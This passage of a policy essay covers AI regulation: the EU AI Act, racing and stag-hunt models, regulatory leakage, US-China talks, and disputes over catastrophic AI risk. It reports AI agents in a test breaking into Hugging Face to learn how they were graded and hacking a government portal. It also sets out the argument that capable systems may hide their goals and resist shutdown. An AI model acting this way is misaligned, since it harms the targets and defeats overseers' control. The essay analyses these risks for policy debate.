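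According to Reuters, the Parliament had suggested that a code should at first bind only the largest developers, most of them American. That would have sheltered Mistral and burdened its rivals, as the infant-industry argument recommends. The three governments rejected the idea because customers might trust smaller European companies less if those companies were exempt. The worry is sensible, but it assumes that safety rules help the firms that follow them, which is roughly the opposite of the argument for weakening the rules.

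The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models have to provide documentation, with some exemptions for open models, and the safety duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's only public model in November 2023 had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By the usual rule of thumb, a model that small would have crossed the threshold only if trained on more than 200 trillion words or word fragments, many times what any developer was using. So the safety duties would not have applied to Mistral until it used far more computation to train a model.

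President Macron was still unhappy. Days after the deal he complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

Mistral's record so far does not support this claim. Two months after the deal on the AI Act, it took a small investment from Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard it described as Europe's independent champion. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the Act's code of practice, although Mensch had just joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the law. In September 2025, a month after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, investors valued it at €11.7 billion, up from around €2 billion at the time of the deal. Nobody can know how Mistral would have done without the law. It is still far behind the American leaders, but it was already far behind before the law existed, and having less money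 and fewer chips is a more likely explanation than the work of complying.

### The Omnibus

The EU has since delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and credit, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rest moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

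The Commission had two reasons for the delay. One was competitiveness, and the other was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. The second reason would justify a delay even to someone who supports the rules, because companies can't sensibly prepare to meet standards that haven't been written.

The Omnibus is poorly designed to help Europe's infant AI industry catch up, because it gives American and Chinese sellers of high-risk systems the same extra time as European ones. It may help European companies that use AI rather than sell it, which is a reasonable but separate goal.

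The Omnibus left the safety duties for the most capable models in place, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them six days after the Omnibus took effect. The Omnibus is therefore also weak evidence that Europe has become less willing to regulate frontier safety.

### How much safety a lead can pay for

Trump's administration worries less about losing sales than about losing the race with China. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His first claim is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government portal. His second claim is more plausible, since a country with better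 models can find and repair its own weaknesses first, but it depends on the developers keeping control of those models.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

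A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

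With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader's government then passes a law that requires a level of 0.5, the runner-up cuts its safety to just under 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster rises to 70%, even though the leader obeyed the law. A safety rule could therefore backfire without any mistake in its design.

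But the result depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is 0.4, the leader can maintain a level of 0.8 anyway, and the law changes nothing. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he gave this as a reason not to slow down or open up. In the model, however, a long lead is what allows the leader to be cautious.

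The result also depends on which teams the law binds. If both must keep safety at 0.5 or higher, the runner-up can no longer undercut the leader by going below that level. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then raise its own safety to almost 0.7 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to about 30%. A shared minimum therefore reduces the risk by more than its own level suggests.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows with the number of teams. If the teams are completely hostile, and capability can vary by as much as a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. They were surprised to find that knowing about capabilities also raises the danger, because teams that know they are in a close race cut their precautions. If the two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the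 chance is 50%. This is a reason for rivals to be more careful about comparing capabilities than about sharing safety methods.

The model leaves out a lot. It has one finish line and one winner, and only the winner's system can do harm, whereas several companies have already lost control of agents in the same year. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so teams can't build trust or punish cheating. The model is best read as a proof that a one-sided rule can backfire, not as an estimate of how likely that is.

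### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say a race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In another game, the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only if it fears that the other will.

The game two governments are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs for one of the governments. In the right-hand column, any race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of zero, so every payoff that involves racing is 30% lower.

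| Outcome | No danger | 30% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.8 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.4 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 0.7 |

With no danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). With the 30% danger, it becomes a stag hunt. The government should still race if its rival races, but it should hold back if its rival does, because racing is then worth 2.8 and holding back is worth 3. The game changes at a danger of 25%, or at 50% if winning alone is worth 6 instead of 4.

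The security argument therefore depends partly on the argument that fears of AI are unjustified. A president who believes that the winner takes everything and that disaster is very unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma and expect China to break any agreement it signs. A president who thinks the danger is large should see a stag hunt and care a lot about finding out what the other side is doing.

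In both games, a government does worst if it holds back alone, so neither game supports a long one-sided pause. But holding back here means giving up a real chance of winning, and a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident doesn't require that.

### A worked example of leakage

Leakage to less regulated countries can undo a rule without any race. The following numbers are only an illustration.

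Suppose the world's AI developers create 100 units of risk, and developers in the home country create 80 of those units. The home government passes a rule that cuts its developers' risk by 25%. If no developer moves abroad, risk from the home country falls from 80 units to 60, and the world's total falls from 100 to 80.

Now suppose 10% of home activity moves to places where it is twice as risky as it was before the rule. The activity that moves used to carry 8 units of risk and now carries 16. The rule cuts the remaining 72 units to 54. With the 20 units that were always abroad, the total is 90, so leakage has halved the benefit. If 20% moves, the total is 48 + 32 + 20 = 100 and the benefit is gone, and if more than 20% moves, the rule increases total risk.

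The assumption that activity becomes twice as risky abroad matters as much as the amount that moves. If activity abroad were only as risky as it had been at home before the rule, the total after 10% had moved would be 82, and the rule would still do some good unless every developer left. An opponent who relies on leakage therefore has to show both that developers would leave and that they would become more careless than they were at home before the rule. They might become more careless if they moved somewhere with weak security or no liability law.

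A stricter rule can remain useful despite more leakage, but it will also drive more activity abroad. In the example, a rule that removed only 1% of home risk would become useless if about 1% of activity moved, although such a light rule would give hardly anyone a reason to move.

### How much would really move

Climate policy offers the closest evidence, since economists have long worried that carbon prices would drive steel and cement production abroad. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). Without a border tax, the studies predicted that on average 14% of the emissions cut at home would be offset by higher emissions abroad. The illustration above is extreme by comparison. When 10% of activity moves, home risk falls by 26 units and foreign risk rises by 16, a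 leakage rate of about 62%. At a rate of 14%, less than 2% of activity would move, and the rule would keep about nine-tenths of its benefit.

An AI company can rent computers in another country much faster than a cement company can build a kiln there, but other factors still make frontier AI development hard to move.

The first is chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced processors, and the American government already controls where many of them may go. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule under which data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence to supply such chips to customers there, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. The rule is meant to keep computing power from China, but under it a developer who moved to one of those countries to escape an American safety rule might still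 need permission from Washington.

Capital and staff are slower to move than a single training run. Data centres take years to build and need power supplies to match, and investors have put most of their money into sites in the United States. Researchers have families, visas and colleagues that make it harder to move. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A company that says it will leave has an interest in being believed, so legislators should want more evidence than the company's word.

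Market access probably matters most, because a developer that leaves a rich country usually still wants to sell there. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Developers can refuse to serve one small country, but few would give up all of those markets at once.

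Such a condition, like the Commission's power over market access, wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model abroad and using it only for its own research. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test rather than in a product. Closing this gap requires a rule that binds the company wherever it trains its models, and only a country where the company has staff or assets can easily enforce such a rule.

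American businesses can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can move abroad, because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models. If preclearance held back American models for months, the loss of customers could become serious. Requiring developers to write a safety plan or report incidents seems unlikely to have that effect.

### China's own rules

China already regulates AI, although the security argument usually assumes that it would not restrain itself. Besides registering their chatbots, Chinese companies have had to follow rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on synthetic media since January 2023, and to label AI-generated content since September 2025. No American developer faces a requirement as demanding as the registration system.

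However, that system mainly regulates the content chatbots produce, and the 2023 measures behind it exempt research and any service that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without the approval it would need to offer the public a harmless chatbot. The American suspicion that China has few binding limits on catastrophic risk is still mostly right, though the safety standards that China is preparing may change this.

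China's experience counts against the claim that regulation ruins an industry. Its companies have worked under a form of preclearance since 2023 and are still the closest competitors to the American leaders, though they might be closer without it.

Estimates of how far China is behind depend on who is speaking and what they are measuring. Trump has put the gap at one to two years. Bessent, speaking of chips, said that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and sometimes by as little as four. That average predates this year's models, but Epoch has less reason than Trump or Bessent to exaggerate the American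 lead.

A rule that delayed American models by a month would use up a seventh of a seven-month lead, or an eighteenth of an eighteen-month one. One such rule would not put China ahead, though several might. The White House has already accepted a delay of roughly that length. Garekar reports that in June it used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Three months later, Trump was still claiming that the United States had a comfortable lead.

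Some safety rules would protect the American lead. If Chinese spies stole the files that make up an American frontier model, the gap would close immediately, regardless of how much each country spent on research. A legal duty to guard those files well is a binding safety measure, and people who worry mainly about China have more reason than most to support it.

### What Xi says he wants

Xi Jinping has spoken often about AI safety this year. Over the summer he said the technology should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to The Standard. In November he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He has also proposed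 an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He presented it to Asian and Pacific leaders a year earlier in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), describing its work as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

Trump thinks this is a trick. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said in September, according to CBS News. He has a point, since the country in second place gains from any slowdown that holds back the leader more than itself, and a speech doesn't commit China to anything. But a ruling party that insists on controlling information also has reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls. Xi's statements fit both explanations. They would be much better evidence of real concern if China set binding rules for its own laboratories or let outsiders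 inspect them.

### The talks in September and November

The US and China have started to talk about AI but have so far agreed on very little that either could enforce. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, which excluded export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet gave no date for the channel to open. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ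 και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Bessent was more ambitious on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such sharing would help in a stag hunt. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls.

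Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is broader than a similar promise that President Biden and Xi made in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not affect how companies train or release models.

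Reports of Trump's speech at the summit differ on one word. According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Standard and VOA also have "globalist", but Business Standard has "robust regulation". "Globalist" would make this an objection to international rules, while "robust" would extend it to any strong domestic rule. No official transcript seems to be public, but "globalist" is more likely because more reports have it and it fits Trump's usual vocabulary. In all these versions, however, he also rejected "anything to control" or "stifle" AI, which is broad enough to cover a domestic law.

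A day later, however, he announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. He said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition concerns cost, not China. If Trump and Xi adopted the same moderate rules and could check on each other, neither country would gain an advantage from the other's compliance, and the security argument against those particular rules would no longer apply. The two leaders have not yet said what the rules would be.

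## The claim that fears of catastrophe are overstated

People who call fears of an AI catastrophe overstated can mean five different things: that the danger is made up, that it is real but very unlikely, that it is distant, that it is unproven, or that talking about it distracts from the harm AI already does.

Each claim leads to a different conclusion about safety laws. If the danger is invented or very unlikely, hardly any rule is worth its cost. If it is distant, catastrophe is unlikely this decade but may not be in the next, so a government has a reason to delay rules but not to reject them permanently. If it is unproven, its size remains unknown, and what a government should do when experts disagree is a separate question. The complaint about distraction concerns lawmakers' time, because a year spent on extinction can't be spent on fraud or discrimination.

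### What Trump and Johnson said

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote six posts about AI on his social network, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of AI to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Taken literally, "hoax" implies that somebody made the danger up. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that his first post listed fears of AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

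David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, makes a fuller version of this claim. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks blames fears of catastrophe on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that someone had coordinated September's wave of warnings to coincide with the election season.

Trump's other remarks don't fit a literal reading of "hoax". On the day of the posts he told a technology conference by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", but also that "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The second remark implies that there is some danger. His complaint a day earlier that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", quoted in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, is a claim about likelihood.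 In November he told CBS that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to explain to reporters on 15 September what Trump meant by "hoax". According to Truthout, Johnson said "We've all seen this movie before" and that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". On this reading, Trump was making a forecast rather than accusing anyone of fraud.

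Johnson's forecast is probably right, but almost nobody he was answering would disagree with it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. So he too thinks most people will probably be alive in ten years. He and Johnson disagree about whether a 10% chance is too high, which Johnson's explanation doesn't address. It also leaves out anything after ten years and any disaster that kills fewer than everyone.

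Other politicians have called the danger distant or unproven without dismissing it. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, published official warnings about AI but said that people shouldn't lose sleep over it "right now". He also asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. In his 2024 letter vetoing SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that regulation had to be "based on empirical evidence and science", but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

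A government that calls the danger unproven ought to seek more evidence, and the American record of doing so is mixed. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. But the small Commerce Department centre that tests new models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

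### Did somebody invent the danger?

This claim is false, and it is the easiest of the five to test. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, long before any company could profit from saying so. Many of the people who are worried today know the technology well. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

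Sincere people can still be wrong. Some companies may also believe in a danger but exaggerate it because they gain from the fear.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against fears of catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and the change to take decades.

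Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology and using it. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and power companies to be even slower to trust AI with decisions that could kill people. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do great harm only if it gets access to money, machines or other people's computers, and that the people defending those things will have AI too.

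They then argue that a company can control even a capable system with imperfect goals by limiting what it can access, monitoring what it does and shutting it down when it misbehaves. Finally, they expect small failures to come well before large ones, which gives society time to learn. If all of this is right, a sudden catastrophe is very unlikely, and governments should prepare for specific dangers instead of restricting who may build AI.

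The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened the first part of this argument. OpenAI's agents caused harm before their release, and slow adoption does not protect against that.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities develop, so the speed of progress in hacking surprised them.

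Narayanan and Kapoor think their prediction about small failures has held up. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their actions, and the public reaction was fierce. This counts in their favour, but small failures help only if someone notices them and acts. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, adds that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether the reaction will change how companies behave.

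Their argument now depends mostly on whether methods of control can keep up with AI capabilities. They are cautiously optimistic, provided that companies invest much more in those methods. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do. Officials can fairly quote them against preclearance, but they don't support the view that governments have no role.

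### LeCun on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that language models can't become intelligent enough to be dangerous in the way people fear. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Suppose each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover once that happens. The chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still right is then

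(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error in each piece, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces is right about once in 22,000 tries. A system like this could never carry out a long plan. LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how that world works. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different design, built around a model of the world that the system uses to predict the results of its actions.

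The formula is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a model can't recover from errors. Human programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish their programs, because they test them and fix what fails. If a model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, its chance of getting through 10,000 pieces rises to about 90%. In July, OpenAI's agents worked on their task for roughly two and a half days, and Olson notes that OpenAI, after its own investigation, named "extreme persistence" on difficult tasks as one of the causes. That is hard to reconcile with the simple version of LeCun's argument, though language models may still have other important limits.

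LeCun's second argument doesn't depend on language models. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and nobody has to build it into a machine. This is a good answer to stories about resentful robots, but a system without that wish can still do harm if breaking the rules helps it achieve its goal. For example, the July agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was graded.

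LeCun is trying to build the more capable kind of AI himself, and he expects it to be controllable by design. So even if he is right about language models, he has shown only that the danger is further away. He does worry about a different danger, and told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter most of the information people see.

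### The record of failed predictions

Johnson's remark about having seen this movie before summarizes a serious argument, that people have often predicted catastrophe from a technology or trend and have nearly always been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. An example from AI is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI released it nine months later without any visible disaster.

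Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the argument more carefully. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom. From that experience they concluded that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that people should examine each route to disaster instead of quoting a single p(doom), slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They see little evidence that the July agents acted of their own volition, but they accept that governments or criminals can do terrible damage with software that isn't autonomous.

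Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate how much a record of failed predictions should count. Under this rule, if *n* similar predictions have all failed, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 failures that is 1 in 52, or about 2%. It takes almost a thousand failures for the chance to fall to 1 in 1,000. The rule assumes that the predictions are alike and that nobody knew anything about them at the start, so the exact figure means little. Still, it shows that a long run of false alarms doesn't make the next alarm safe to ignore when the loss would be enormous.

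The record of past predictions is also biased. Nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record must have failed, whether the danger was large or small. This bias doesn't apply to predictions of famine, because people would have survived to record the correct ones. People also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. For example, governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering.

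### How developers could lose control

The Breakthrough writers are right to ask for a route to disaster. A UN scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four steps:

1. Companies will build systems that are better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and most other kinds of work that give people power.
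2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers didn't intend.
3. The makers won't be able to find and correct this in time.
4. The systems will do damage so large that people can't recover from it.

Companies are openly trying to bring about the first step and have strong commercial reasons to do so. The second follows from how they train models. Developers reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing goals into a model, so the model may learn to pursue the score itself or something else that usually goes along with it.

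The third step makes AI different from an ordinary faulty product. A system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to hide its intentions and avoid correction, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has made this argument for years, asked at a conference in November how people can keep power forever over entities much more powerful than themselves.

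The fourth step is the most speculative and has the least evidence. It might involve an engineered disease, an attack on critical infrastructure, or a slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a more detailed version of the argument. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of system by 2070, an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to, and a 40% chance that systems with safe goals would be much harder to build than attractive systems with unsafe ones. He then gave a 65% chance that some of the unsafe systems would seek power in harmful ways, a 40% chance that this would grow until humanity had lost control, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe.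 Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The figures multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This also shows why reasonable people can reach such different estimates. A sceptic who halves each of Carlsmith's six figures ends up with 0.08%, which is 64 times lower than his estimate.

Sceptics can probably argue best against the third step. Customers don't want agents that disobey them, so companies have a strong incentive to fix the problem, and they can practise on weak systems first. Russell and others would reply that a method that works on a weak system may fail on one that can tell when people are testing it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, went further, telling TVW that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically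 wrong". The four steps don't justify that much confidence, because each could fail.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest series of surveys on this question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has been asking AI researchers about the future since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the group's fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them.

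Respondents gave an average chance of about 18% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. About half of respondents put the chance below 10%, but 26% put it at 25% or more, which raised the average above the median.

These results are easy to misquote because the question covered both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all", but the figure for extinction alone is presumably lower.

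The low response rate is a bigger problem, since worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, researchers who give at least a 10% chance would make up about 26% of those invited, rather than the 51% found among respondents. About a quarter of the field would still see a serious danger. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

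The wording of a question also affects the answers. In its previous survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked slightly different questions of different people among the 2,778 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe loss of power was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people were unable to control AI. Both can't be right, because a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Apparently, mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

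According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it deliberately asks several versions of some survey questions to find out how much the wording matters, and it reports the differences. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that the questions encourage extreme answers. The 2024 survey contains an even larger discrepancy on a related subject. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave even odds on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Given this 56-year gap, their estimates of extinction risk are probably imprecise too.

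The surveys are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, and poor evidence of how large it is.

Worried researchers also don't agree on what to do. In a 2024 survey, 34% said faster development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower and 29% said the current pace. More than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys used different questions.

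Other groups' findings seem even more alarming, partly because of whom they ask. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, according to the Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* from SMARTmania. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that the sample is not representative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe met or exceeded what they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence,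 supported the survey.

### What forecasters expect

AI researchers know how models work, but they have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts, explained them to one another and revised them over several months. The institute published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

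| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | about 2% | 12% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the more sceptical group. Articles that quote only the experts' 3% figure, such as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, leave out the sceptical group's estimate.

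The superforecasters have the better general record, but not on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, but their underestimate of AI progress is relevant to how far their low forecasts can be relied on.

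Even the superforecasters' figures are not negligible for policy. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, their 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity comes to about 1 in 370 per decade. With the invented figures from the section on industry, a disclosure law was worth its cost above 1 in 1,000 and preclearance above 1 in 90. On those figures the superforecasters should support the disclosure law and reject preclearance, while the experts, at about 1 in 65 per decade, should support both. (The deaths of a tenth of humanity would also be a far greater loss than the $50 trillion assumed there, which makes both rules look better.)

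A newer study should be read more cautiously than its headlines suggest. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. According to IDM, the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. All 18 risks might cause catastrophes by this definition, and do serious harm, without bringing humanity close to extinction.

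### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, came close to this view in a speech in London in November 2023. She asked whether it isn't existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. But she wanted governments to deal with both kinds of harm and didn't say that the fear of extinction was overstated.

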